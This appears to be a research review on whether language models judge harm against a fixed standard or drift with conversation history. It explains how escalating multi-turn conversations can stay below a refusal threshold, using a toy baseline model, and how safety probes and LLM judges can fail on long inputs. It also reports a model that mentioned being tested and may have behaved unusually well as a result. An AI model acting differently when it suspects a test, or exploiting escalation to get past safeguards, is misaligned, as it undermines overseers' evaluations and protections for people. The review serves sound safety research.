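# Whether language models judge harm against the conversation or against a fixed standard

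## What would it mean to judge harm relative to the conversation?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse requests that would help someone do serious harm. To do this, a model needs some way to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A model's *harm judgment* is its assessment of how harmful a message is. The model may state this judgment as a *verdict*, an answer that a request is harmful or acceptable. Researchers can also try to read the judgment from the numbers the model computes while processing the message.

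Either reading may depend on the *history*, meaning everything in the conversation before the message being judged. Some dependence is clearly right, because earlier messages often settle what a request is about. Other dependence looks like a mistake. A box feels lighter to someone who has just put down a heavy one, and a model might similarly rate a request as mild because the previous three were worse. A harm judgment is *anchored* if it changes only when the history changes the relevant facts. Any other change is *drift*. Drift matters most in an *escalating conversation*, where requests move from harmless to harmful in small steps. A model that compares each request with the last few may never refuse, because each request is only slightly worse than those before it.

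### What a chat model reads at each turn

A chat model works from the text of a conversation rather than from a memory of it. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains widely used language-model software, explains that every chat model continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The software joins all the messages into one sequence and adds markers to show who is speaking, and the model writes what comes next.

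The model itself keeps nothing between turns. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells developers to send the full history every time. Even when OpenAI's servers store the conversation for a developer, the company bills all the earlier tokens as input. So at turn nine the model processes turns one to eight again, including its own replies, much as it would process a long transcript at the start of a new conversation.

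"Again" is slightly inaccurate, because software usually stores the computations for earlier tokens to avoid repeating them. Hugging Face's *Caching*, another guide in the same series, explains this and notes that each new token draws on all the earlier ones. Storing the computations works because the model's representation of a token never changes in response to later tokens. The representation of message five can therefore depend on messages one to four but not on message six. If a model calls message five harmless when it arrives and harmful four turns later, the second verdict comes from new computation at the later turn, which uses the same stored representations of the earlier messages.

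### Reading harm from activations

The model processes each token in successive stages called layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of axes. A *direction* is a line in that space along which a concept appears to vary. For example, harmful messages tend to lie further along a harm direction than harmless ones.

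The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, did this with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts (the residual stream is the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to). The procedure is to run each prompt through the model and record one list of activations for it at a chosen layer, then average the lists for the harmful prompts, giving m₁, and those for the harmless prompts, giving m₀. The direction w is the difference, scaled to length one:

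w = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

A new message with activations h gets the score h · w, the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose each message has two activations instead of thousands, the harmful average is (5, 6), and the harmless average is (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8). A new message with activations (4, 5) then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The harmful average scores 7.8 and the harmless average 2.8, so the new message scores closer to the harmful average.

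Whether w stands for harm depends on the examples. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), the subtraction roughly isolates a concept when the two groups are similar on average in every other respect. It is easy to violate this condition by accident. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in one standard collection all end in a full stop while most of the harmless ones do not, and had to strip the punctuation because a detector of full stops could have passed for a detector of harm. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) used 100 pairs of goals, one harmful and one harmless on the same topic, so that the topic cancels. Harmful requests in escalating conversations also tend to come late, so Husieva and Alvarez computed a further direction from the same goals placed after harmless filler turns. This separates the effect of depth from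 the effect of what came before.

A model also may not have a single harm direction. Llorente-Saguer read the same layer in two ways, by taking the highest value of each activation across the message's tokens and by using only the last token. The two resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart, though both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. A claim that "the harm signal" changed during a conversation is therefore a claim about one way of reading it. A harm score also doesn't determine what the model will do, since *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that harmfulness and refusal have different directions.

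A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. The simplest kind scores activations along a direction. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for attempts to misuse Google's model for cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. In that set-up, the probe computes a score from the activations, and a separate threshold sets how high the score must be to act on.

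Researchers usually grade a probe by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, suppose three harmful messages score 9, 6 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 2 and 1. The harmful message scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Google describes the measure as an aggregate over all possible thresholds. This is convenient because nobody has to choose a threshold, but it also means that AUROC can miss a shift in the scores. If a long conversation history lowers all six scores by 4, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a fixed threshold of 3.5 that caught all three harmful messages before the shift now catches only one.

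So a high AUROC late in a conversation does not show that the harm judgment has held steady. Even without any conversation history, a detector with a high AUROC can miss many harmful prompts at a given threshold. Llorente-Saguer's best directions reached an average AUROC of 0.982 across twelve small models, but they caught only about 80 percent of harmful prompts when the threshold allowed one false alarm per hundred harmless ones. A dedicated safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught 30 percent at the same false alarm rate.

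### Three ways a history can change the judgment

Someone asks how to open a certain model of padlock without the key. If the earlier messages describe a garden shed and a lost key ring, the request is harmless. If they describe a neighbour's bicycle, it is a request for help with theft. The words of the last message are identical, and a model that gave both the same score would be the faulty one. Here the history *supplies facts about the request*: what it refers to, who would bear the harm, what the person intends. A judgment that follows such facts is still anchored. (Which facts count, and against what state of affairs one should measure harm in the first place, is a matter of dispute among philosophers.)

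A conversation's history can also *move the threshold*. The model still rates the padlock request as, say, 6 out of 10 for seriousness, but after a run of requests rated 8 and 9, it calls a request harmful only at 7 or above. No fact about the padlock or its owner has changed. This is drift, and in the terms Kramár and colleagues use, the score has stayed the same while the threshold has risen.

The last possibility is that the conversation history changes what an internal score means. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted an "ethics" direction to a model's answers to yes/no questions asked with no history. They then subtracted the score of the unethical answer to each question from the score of the ethical one, and summed the differences. This margin was positive with no history, but turned negative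 after a short exchange that declared an "opposite day" and showed the model giving inverted answers. The unethical answers now scored higher overall on the "ethics" direction. Lampinen and colleagues thought it plausible that the direction had tracked the answer that seemed correct in the conversation, which is normally the ethical one.

This also counts as drift, at least in the harm judgment as the probe measures it, because the reading changed while the facts stayed the same. But it is harder to interpret than a moved threshold, because the model's assessment may have changed or the probe may have stopped measuring that assessment. Much more ordinary histories can also make a reading unreliable. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and that one common design raised too many false alarms on long inputs, which means its score responded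 to something about them other than harm.

### A running baseline

A simple illustrative model shows what a moving threshold could do. It is a toy with invented numbers, and nobody has shown that a language model computes anything like it. Let x be the severity of the current request, and let b be a *running baseline*, a reference level set by recent turns. Then

perceived harm = x − k·b

The number k runs from 0 to 1. At k = 0 the judgment is anchored to severity alone. At k = 1 it is fully relative and depends only on the gap between the request and the recent level. The model refuses when perceived harm, x − k·b, reaches 3, which happens exactly when x reaches 3 + k·b. Subtracting a baseline from the score therefore produces the same verdicts as raising the threshold by the same amount. Telling the two apart would require looking inside the model to check whether the internal score follows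 x or x − k·b.

Now let k = 1 and let severity rise by 1 each turn, from 1 to 8. The baseline starts at 1, and after each request it moves halfway toward that request's severity.

| Turn | Severity x | Baseline b | Perceived harm x − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.13 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.06 | 1.94 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.03 | 1.97 |
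| 8 | 8 | 6.02 | 1.98 |

The gap in the last column rises toward 2 and levels off, however long the requests keep escalating. Each turn, the baseline closes half the gap and the next request adds 1, so the new gap is half the old one plus 1. Only a gap of 2 stays the same under this rule. The gap therefore never reaches 3, the threshold for refusal. If the same person had opened with the request of severity 8, the baseline would still have been 1, the gap would have been 7, and the model would have refused at once.

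The climb gets through because its steps are small relative to the speed of the baseline. If severity rises by s each turn and the baseline covers a fraction a of the distance, the gap settles at s/a, so a faster baseline lets larger steps through. With a baseline that moves halfway, any climb in steps smaller than 1.5 passes. A baseline with a longer memory, one that covers only a quarter of the distance, would let the gap grow toward 4, and the model would refuse at turn six.

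Even a partly relative judgment can delay refusal. If we write perceived harm as (1 − k)·x + k·(x − b), then for any k below 1 the raw severity still counts, and the model must eventually refuse. It refuses at turn three when k = 0, at turn five when k = 0.5, and only at turn thirteen when k = 0.9, by which point the severity would be far above 8, where this climb stopped.

The toy model goes wrong because it subtracts the running average, not because it keeps one. One probe design that Kramár and colleagues tested applies the same halfway rule to the scores of successive tokens and takes the average's highest value as the harm score, so a run of suspicious tokens raises the score.

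### Contrast and assimilation

Psychologists have long known that when people judge a series of items, earlier items influence later judgments. A judgment can shift away from the preceding items, which is called *contrast*, or toward them, which is called *assimilation*. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, a study of how people rate faces and ringtones, defines contrast more specifically as a shift away from the value of the previous item, and assimilation as a shift toward the previous response. A chat history contains both items and responses, since the user's requests are the items and the model's own replies are the responses.

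The running baseline above is a model of contrast. It predicts that a moderate request will look mild after severe ones. After the climb in the table, the baseline is about 7, so a request of severity 4 has a perceived harm of −3. The model would have refused the same request as an opening request, when it would have scored 3. Contrast also predicts that a borderline request will look worse after a long run of harmless ones. Assimilation instead predicts that the moderate request will look more harmful than it would alone if it follows severe requests that the model called harmful, and that the borderline request will look more innocent after a harmless run.

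Yet the two predictions can agree on the slow climb. We can model assimilation by replacing the toy model's baseline with a pull from past verdicts. Each acceptance adds 3 to the pull, the old pull halves every turn, and perceived harm is severity minus the pull. The pull grows from 0 to 3, then 4.5, and continues toward a ceiling of 6. At turn eight it is 5.95, so the request of severity 8 has a perceived harm of about 2.05 and the model accepts it. If the same request came first, its perceived harm would be 8. Because the pull has a ceiling, the rule fires at turn nine, whereas the fully relative judge, with its rising baseline, would have gone on accepting forever.

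Both forces can act on the same judge. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* recounts a 1968 experiment in which loudness ratings shifted toward the sound just before and away from sounds two to five trials back. In 2018 the psychologist Robert Wilson proposed a formal model with a separate term for each force. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) explains that in this model the probability of putting an item in a category depends on the item itself, a weighted sum of past items and a weighted sum of past responses, with older entries counting for less. Past items push the new judgment away from them, while past responses make repeating a response more likely.

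Devine and colleagues applied this model to 120 people who sorted coloured dots into blue and purple and research proposals into ethical and unethical. People tend to widen a category when examples of it become rare, so they start to call purplish dots blue when blue dots are scarce. The 60 older participants did this less than the 60 younger ones, and in the fitted model a stronger habit of repeating earlier answers accounted for part of the difference. This suggests that assimilation can partly cancel contrast in people. A judge whose verdicts look steady may therefore have two opposed biases, which could stop offsetting each other in a different setting.

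Artificial networks may not show the human pattern. One explanation for the widening category is range-frequency theory, which holds that people place an item by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and by its rank among recent items. This is close to using a running baseline. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a small neural network with a short-term memory would show the same shift after training on sequences in which one category became rare. It shifted the other way, favouring the common category and missing about 39 percent of the rare items. The network had a single hidden unit and learned one numerical boundary, so the result is weak evidence about chat models. But it shows that learning from sequences doesn't always produce the human shift, so the direction of the effect in language models has to be tested by experiment.

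An escalating conversation is a poor experiment for finding out why a model accepts the last request. The model's threshold may have moved, or its internal score for the request may have changed, and the cause may differ between cases. A more informative comparison places the same moderate request after severe items in one conversation and after harmless items in another, with nothing in either that changes the facts.

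## Do a model's verdicts move with the items it has just judged?

The best-known evidence that people's categories move with the items they have seen is a psychology paper, *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018). Volunteers saw long series of items and answered the same yes/no question about each one. In the simplest study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and said whether each was blue. One group saw the same mix of colours throughout, while the other saw half its dots from the blue end for the first 200 trials, after which blue dots gradually fell to 6 percent. By the last 200 trials, the second group was calling dots blue that it had rejected at the start, while the first group's answers had barely changed.

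The same thing happened with judgments more closely related to harm. In one study, people judged whether the person in each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. In another, they acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed experiments. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see threats in more neutral faces, and when unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Participants who saw a constant mix showed neither change.

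Levari and colleagues told some participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and told others to keep their idea of blue constant and paid some of them to do so, but participants still widened the category. The category also widened when blue dots became rarer suddenly rather than gradually.

The variant most relevant to an escalating conversation is the one in which blue dots became more common, which led people to call fewer dots blue. If judgments of harm work the same way, a run of harmful requests should make a judge more lenient, but Levari and colleagues tried this reversal only with dots. By contrast, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, observers typically become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, and the direction of the shift can depend on whether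 they get feedback after each answer. The human results are a reason to test language models, but not a good basis for predicting what they will do.

### The same item after good and bad ones

A close analogue in language models comes from grading search results. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, gave models batches of passages to score from 0 to 3 for relevance to a query. Each batch opened with four or eight passages that human assessors had graded all 3 or all 0. The remaining passages, which the assessors had graded 2, were the same in both versions. The instructions defined each score in words, so the opening passages should have made no difference.

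The opening passages made a large difference. With four opening passages and four test passages, GPT-4's scores for the test passages averaged 1.08 across the ten queries when the opening passages were highly relevant and 1.67 when they were irrelevant. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 shifted in the same direction on most queries. Chen and colleagues call this *threshold priming*. It is contrast in the sense used above, because good passages made middling ones look worse. The larger Llama 2 model was an exception in longer batches. With eight opening and eight test passages, it scored the test passages slightly higher after relevant ones, 1.75 against 1.70. All four models are now old, and they were judging relevance rather than harm, but the design isolates the effect of the preceding items well.

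A larger study, *AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026), included judgments about harmful comments. It analysed 84,088 responses from 12 models, from small ones that run on a personal computer to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models judged whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each question had seven clearly good test items, seven borderline ones and seven clearly bad ones. A model judged each item either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts. Those earlier verdicts were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes" or evenly split. Sid-Ali ran every combination ten times.

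The earlier verdicts were correct, so a history of mostly "no" verdicts was also a history of mostly bad comments, including hate speech and threats. The study therefore puts the same borderline comment after severe comments in one conversation and after harmless ones in another.

Sid-Ali reports an average shift of about five percentage points (a score of −0.054) and interprets it as a push toward "no", with mostly "no" histories having about one and a half times the effect of mostly "yes" histories, and even balanced histories making models more negative. However, the study's definition of the score implies that all three kinds of history made models more willing to say "yes". After a mostly "no" or balanced history, the score is the share of "no" answers minus the share of "no" answers in a fresh conversation, so the scores of −0.113 and −0.101 mean that models said "no" less often. After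 a mostly "yes" history, the score uses the share of "yes" answers instead, so the score of +0.053 means that models said "yes" more often.

Other results in the study fit the definition better than the interpretation. When GPT-4.1 Nano reviewed code in a fresh conversation, the probability that it would begin its answer with "Yes" was 0.13. Every history Sid-Ali tested raised that probability, including the mostly "no" ones, and a small Llama model behaved the same way. In a follow-up with these two models, mostly "no" histories produced scores as low as −0.39. That can't be a 39-point rise in "no" answers if the models already answered "no" nearly 90 percent of the time.

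In the most extreme examples, the verdicts also move toward acceptance. In a fresh conversation, GPT-4.1 Nano called the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" inappropriate ten times out of ten. After ten turns of mostly "no" verdicts, it called it appropriate every time. Sid-Ali has released the raw answers, so a recount could settle which way the verdicts moved across the whole study.

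If we apply the definition as written, Sid-Ali's averages and fitted coefficients imply the following changes in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points relative to a fresh conversation:

| Earlier verdicts | Clearly good items | Borderline items | Clearly bad items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | +14 | +21 | −1 | +11 |
| Evenly split | +14 | +16 | 0 | +10 |
| Mostly "yes" | +12 | +4 | 0 | +5 |

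The kind of items the models had already judged affected their verdicts on borderline items much more than on clearly good ones. Acceptance of clearly good items rose by 12 to 14 points after any series of judged items. Acceptance of borderline items rose by 21 points after mostly bad items but only 4 after mostly good ones. This 17-point gap is a contrast effect, in the same direction as threshold priming.

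Sid-Ali instead reports that models appear to follow the history when it agrees with the correct answer (a score of +0.055) and resist it when it disagrees (−0.116). But the same two averages can arise without any pull toward earlier verdicts, because histories of every kind in the table increase "yes" answers to good and borderline items. This increase counts as following a "yes" history and as resisting a "no" history.

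### Which verdicts move, and by how much

Sid-Ali expresses most effects as *d*, the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. The overall *d* of −0.17 is small by convention. The shift was larger on items where a model's answers had varied across ten fresh conversations. On the most uncertain items, *d* was −0.36, compared with −0.15 on items where the model had given the same answer every time. Clearly bad items had an average score of 0.004, which is indistinguishable from no shift.

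These figures combine scores that measure "no" answers with scores that measure "yes" answers, so they are a better guide to which verdicts move than to how far they move. A simpler measure is how often a model's most common answer changed. This happened in 15 percent of all combinations of model, item and history. The rate was 29 percent for code, 11 percent for comments and 6 percent for meals. Sid-Ali suggests that "production-ready" is a vaguer standard than "appropriate", so it leaves more room for the history to affect the verdict.

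The evidence is therefore weakest for the question about comments, which is the closest to harm. For comments, d was −0.12, and when Sid-Ali allowed for the small number of test items, the plausible range was −0.23 to +0.01, which just includes zero. The examples from GPT-4.1 Nano show that a history can completely reverse a verdict on a rude comment, but they are the most extreme of many and come from one of the most susceptible models.

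Larger models usually shifted less. The effect shrank from d = −0.34 in GPT-4.1 Nano to −0.17 in GPT-5.2, and from −0.22 in Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.17 in Claude Opus 4.6. One small model, Qwen3 4B, had a significant effect in the opposite direction. About 7 percent of responses gave no clear yes or no. Many of these came from Claude Opus 4.6, which tended to say that the answer depended on something. If every unclear response had counted against the effect, the overall d would have been only −0.025, but they are unlikely to all have pointed the same way.

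### How much history it takes

In Sid-Ali's main experiment, five earlier items had about the same effect as fifty. A running baseline would produce this result if it adjusted quickly. In the toy model above, the baseline moves halfway toward each new item, so after five equally severe items it has covered 97 percent of the distance, and another 45 can add almost nothing. Sid-Ali tested no history shorter than five items, so the experiment can't show how quickly the effect appears.

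The effect may also keep growing as the history gets longer. Sid-Ali measured the probability of "Yes" directly in the small Llama model. Between 5 and 50 turns of history, it rose by a further 4 points when the history was mostly "no" and by a further 13 points when the history was mostly "yes". In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's average gap between the two versions of the batch grew from 0.50 to 0.77 when the opening run went from four passages to eight, with eight test passages in each case.

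A running baseline should also give more weight to recent items. Sid-Ali tested this by placing five turns from a mostly "no" history at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or spread throughout it, and filling the other 45 turns with balanced judgments. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. Sid-Ali concludes that five biased turns are enough to shift the verdicts wherever they appear. But 50 balanced turns with no biased turns gave the same two models scores of −0.30 and −0.45 on the same code, an average of about −0.38. The balanced turns alone could account for the whole shift, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether the position of the biased turns matters.

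Sid-Ali then replaced the balanced judgments with 50 general-knowledge questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. The scores shrank to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano, which is within chance, and to −0.18 for Llama. Most of the shift therefore comes from seeing other items judged rather than from the length of the conversation.

One explanation is that the judged items work as examples. In a fresh conversation both models rejected most of the code, although a third of it was clearly good and another third was borderline. A history that contains both accepted and rejected code shows roughly what standard the person asking uses, and the models may have relaxed theirs to match. This would explain why clearly good items gain about the same amount from every kind of history, but not why borderline items gain so much more after bad items than after good ones.

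### Shifts toward the surroundings

Harmful sentences in a long list seem to have the opposite effect. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small open models numbered lists of harmful and harmless sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, and asked them to list the harmful ones. Harmful sentences made up 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent of each list, and the lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens.

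The models caught a larger share of the harmful sentences when the list contained more of them. Contrast alone would have the opposite effect, making a mildly offensive sentence easier to miss among many offensive ones. The models also made more mistakes on harmless sentences when half the list was harmful, because they had become more likely to call any sentence harmful. The best balance came when about 25 percent of the list was harmful. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that really are harmful, rose too, but this is weaker evidence because it would rise even if the model's standard stayed fixed. For example, a model that always catches 60 percent of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones has a precision of 24 percent when 5 percent of the list is harmful, and 86 percent when half of it is.

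This result resembles assimilation but may have another cause, because the models were not judging one item after another. They read the whole list and then searched it, and a few harmful sentences among hundreds may be hard to find. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones, the models caught fewer of the harmful ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also noticed that a model flagged close to the true share of sentences, even when it flagged the wrong ones. They suggest that the list gives the model a better idea of *how many* sentences are harmful than of *which* ones. A model that estimates the number of harmful sentences and then flags that many would catch more of them when they are common, without having changed its idea of harm.

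Earlier scores affect verdicts more directly. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues ran 192,000 evaluations in which the judging model sometimes saw a score from an earlier attempt at the task. Ratings moved toward that score in seven of eight models. The models had no other items to compare, so the earlier score alone caused the shift.

The small network that Albrecht and Spektor trained also moved toward the common category. They suggest that the human effect may need something the network lacked, such as sensitivity to context or internal feedback. But their network is only loosely comparable to a chat model, because it learned by changing its weights, and a chat model's weights stay fixed during a conversation.

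These results need not conflict with the contrast in the other experiments. In the model of human judgment that Devine and colleagues used, past items push the next judgment away while past responses pull it closer. Sid-Ali's histories contain both, since they pair every bad item with a "no". If both effects are present, the items in a mostly "no" history push borderline judgments toward "yes", the verdicts push them toward "no", and the 17-point gap is what remains after the two partly cancel. To measure the effects separately, one would keep the items the same and change the verdicts, for instance by including bad comments that the model had apparently approved. Sid-Ali used only correct verdicts and lists incorrect ones as untested. Incorrect verdicts matter for escalating conversations, where the model's past replies are acceptances and so push in the same direction as the items.

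### A change in how the scale is used

Earlier judgments can also change later ratings without pushing them all in one direction. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Two models, GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the amounts under three conditions: each amount on its own, one at a time with earlier ratings in view, and all in a single list.

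Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with a power law, in which the strength of the feeling is proportional to the amount raised to an exponent ρ. If ρ is 1, twice the money gets twice the rating. If ρ is close to 0, every amount gets nearly the same rating. The exponents were about 0.16 to 0.20 for amounts seen alone, 0.34 to 0.56 with earlier ratings in view, and 0.87 to 0.98 in a list. A £12 win is 60 times a 20p win, but its rating is only 2.3 times as high if ρ is 0.2, compared with 49 times as high if ρ is 0.95.

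If ratings of harm behave in a similar way, a model that sees one comment at a time might give a rude remark and a death threat almost the same score. If it saw both, it would have a reason to separate them, and the score for the rude remark would fall. An experimenter who saw a moderate item rated as milder after a severe one could easily conclude that the model was using a running baseline, subtracting an average of recent items, when it was spreading its ratings across the scale. Spreading requires the model to have seen the severe item at some point, while the effect of a running baseline depends on how recently severe items appeared and how many there were. Marks and Vollberg's study can't distinguish the two explanations for harm because it concerned money, and even for money, some runs with earlier ratings in view stayed close to all-or-nothing.

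A judgment made without history isn't necessarily correct. In the study of long lists, Llama 3 flagged 71 percent of the sentences in a hate-speech collection when it saw them one at a time, although only 38 percent were hateful. When it saw many together, the share it flagged was much closer to 38 percent. Sid-Ali recommends a fresh conversation for each important judgment. This prevents earlier items from affecting the judgment, but it can't correct a standard that was too harsh or too coarse to begin with.

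### How well a running baseline fits

A running baseline predicts both the contrast on borderline items and threshold priming, but so do other mechanisms. Even for the blue dots, the mechanism is unsettled. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that the size and timing of the human effect fit both range-frequency theory, which places each item among those already seen, and a theory in which people keep adjusting a threshold. It also reports that the mix of colours changed how similar people found them, even when nobody had to categorise them, which suggests that more than a threshold shifts in people.

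Sid-Ali argues that the shift in language models is not a threshold effect either, because the probability of "Yes" changed gradually across many items instead of a few answers flipping at a boundary. That rules out tiny changes in probability as the cause of all the flips, but it doesn't show whether the model's internal assessment of the item changed. The probability of "Yes" would also change gradually if the assessment stayed the same and the threshold moved.

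In Sid-Ali's study, the rejection rate for clearly bad items stayed within about one point of the rate in a fresh conversation, whatever kind of history came before. This rules out the most extreme version of a running baseline, in which a model judges each item only against the ones before it. After a run of hate speech and threats, such a model would let another threat pass because it was no worse than the rest.

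A partly relative judge fits the experiment better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge in the toy model subtracts 30 percent of the baseline from an item's severity and rejects anything that still scores 3 or more. In a fresh conversation, where the baseline is 1, a borderline item of severity 4 scores 3.7 and the judge rejects it. After severe items have raised the baseline to 8, the same item scores 1.6 and passes, but the judge still rejects an item of severity 9, which scores 6.6. As in the experiment, only the verdict on the borderline item changes. A judge that spreads its ratings across the scale could produce the same pattern.

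Sid-Ali also tested a sequence that gets progressively worse. Three small models judged all 21 items for a question in one conversation, first seven good items, then seven borderline, then seven bad, with their own answers left in view. The share of "no" answers rose from 7 percent among the good items to 100 percent when the bad ones began, and it stayed there. A fully relative judge whose baseline adjusted quickly would have rejected the first bad item or two and then started accepting the rest. The models did not, although seeing their own growing run of "no" answers may have helped them keep rejecting. In an escalating conversation where a model has agreed to every request so far, its previous answers would all be acceptances.

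## How well does a trained standard hold as context accumulates?

In the experiments above, short runs of similar items mostly moved verdicts on borderline cases. But a model learns its standard of harm through a great deal of training, so a conversation might do little to change it. Some experiments suggest the standard is hard to shift even on purpose, while in others models stopped holding to it within a few turns.

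### Judges that keep their trained definition

Many companies use a language model as a *judge*, which reads a request and a written safety policy and labels the request safe or unsafe. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety classification. They measured how often a verdict changes when the text around the request changes. *Context-sensitivity* is the share of requests whose verdict changes when the judge also sees some background information c. *Steerability* is the share whose verdict changes when a new policy s′ replaces the original policy s. If f(x | s) is the verdict on request x under policy s, and there are N requests, then

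context-sensitivity = (number of requests where f(x + c | s) ≠ f(x | s)) / N

steerability = (number of requests where f(x | s′) ≠ f(x | s)) / N

A judge that changes 10 of 200 verdicts under a new policy has a steerability of 5 percent. Steerability doesn't measure whether the changes were correct, so Alloula and colleagues also compared the verdicts with human labels.

A test of context-sensitivity used 194 English requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, chosen so that a reader who didn't know the term couldn't tell whether the request was safe. A short explanation of the term raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of unsafe requests the judge catches.) An anchored judgment should change like this, because the explanation supplies a fact about what the request means. Explanations of unrelated terms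 caused no notable drop in F1.

On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explaining regional terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most judges already knew them. The judges kept more than 70 percent of their verdicts when given extra context. However, an F1 score can stay stable while individual verdicts change in both directions. The judges that changed most after relevant explanations also tended to change most after irrelevant ones, which suggests that some of the measured sensitivity is just instability.

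The judges resisted new policies much more strongly. One policy classified all sexual content as unsafe and all content about self-harm as safe. Another classified any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even neutral information. On the multilingual requests, these policies required changing over 15 percent of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5 percent. Removing the original policy changed their accuracy by no more than 0.02. The judges seem to have been applying a definition from their training all along, and the original policy happened to agree with it.

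Most of the judges could follow a policy that redefined "unsafe". When a policy declared only ball sports unsafe, they labelled over 95 percent of a set of sports texts correctly. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts under the new policies. This usually made them more accurate, but in one of ten comparisons accuracy fell from 68 to 49 percent.

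This rigidity is a problem for a company that needs the judge to follow its own moderation policy, but it is useful when a user announces halfway through a conversation that something harmful now counts as harmless. The experiment gives only indirect evidence that such a user would fail, because each judge saw a single quoted request with no conversation before it.

### A hundred harmful answers in the history

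Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested a much longer history. "Disposition drift" there means any change in a model's stable tendencies, so it is broader than drift in a harm judgment. Kaplan placed 100 medical exchanges before each new question, written as though Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had given the answers. The answers were all correct in one version and all subtly harmful in the other. If past responses pull new ones toward them, as in the toy model of assimilation, the harmful version should have made the model's new answers worse.

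After 100 harmful exchanges, the model answered 194 of 240 new medical questions, and Kaplan's automatic classifier found no harmful answers among them. The classifier recognises only about 77 percent of harmful answers, but it would probably have flagged at least one if the true rate were above 2 percent. Kaplan also tested whether the model would take opportunities to gain resources or influence for itself. Its answers differed by 0.9 percentage points between the two versions, and Kaplan estimates that the test could have missed a difference of up to about 2.5 points. But after training on 6,000 harmful answers of the same kind, the model gave harmful advice on 54 percent of medical questions when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

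The harmful history did make the model less likely to finish its answers. It left 46 of the 240 medical questions unanswered because it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens, and it failed to finish 55 of 790 other questions. After 100 correct exchanges, it finished them all. Its reasoning mentioned being tested in 75 percent of the questions after harmful exchanges, compared with 39 percent after correct ones, and a model may behave unusually well when its reasoning identifies a possible test.

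Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning switched on, and reasoning hid most of the effect of harmful training. The retrained model gave harmful advice on only 7 percent of questions when it reasoned first. The test also provides little evidence on whether harmful requests make later ones look milder, because the medical questions in the history were ordinary and only the answers were harmful. Kaplan did check whether the model still refused harmful requests, but with 35 requests the check could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more.

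### Opinions that change with discussion and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found much less stability. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that added text to its context, and then asked the question again. In one set of tasks, the model discussed a moral dilemma or a possibly unsafe request for up to ten rounds with another model that took the opposite view. The other model either debated freely or used an assigned persuasion technique, such as presenting relevant facts.

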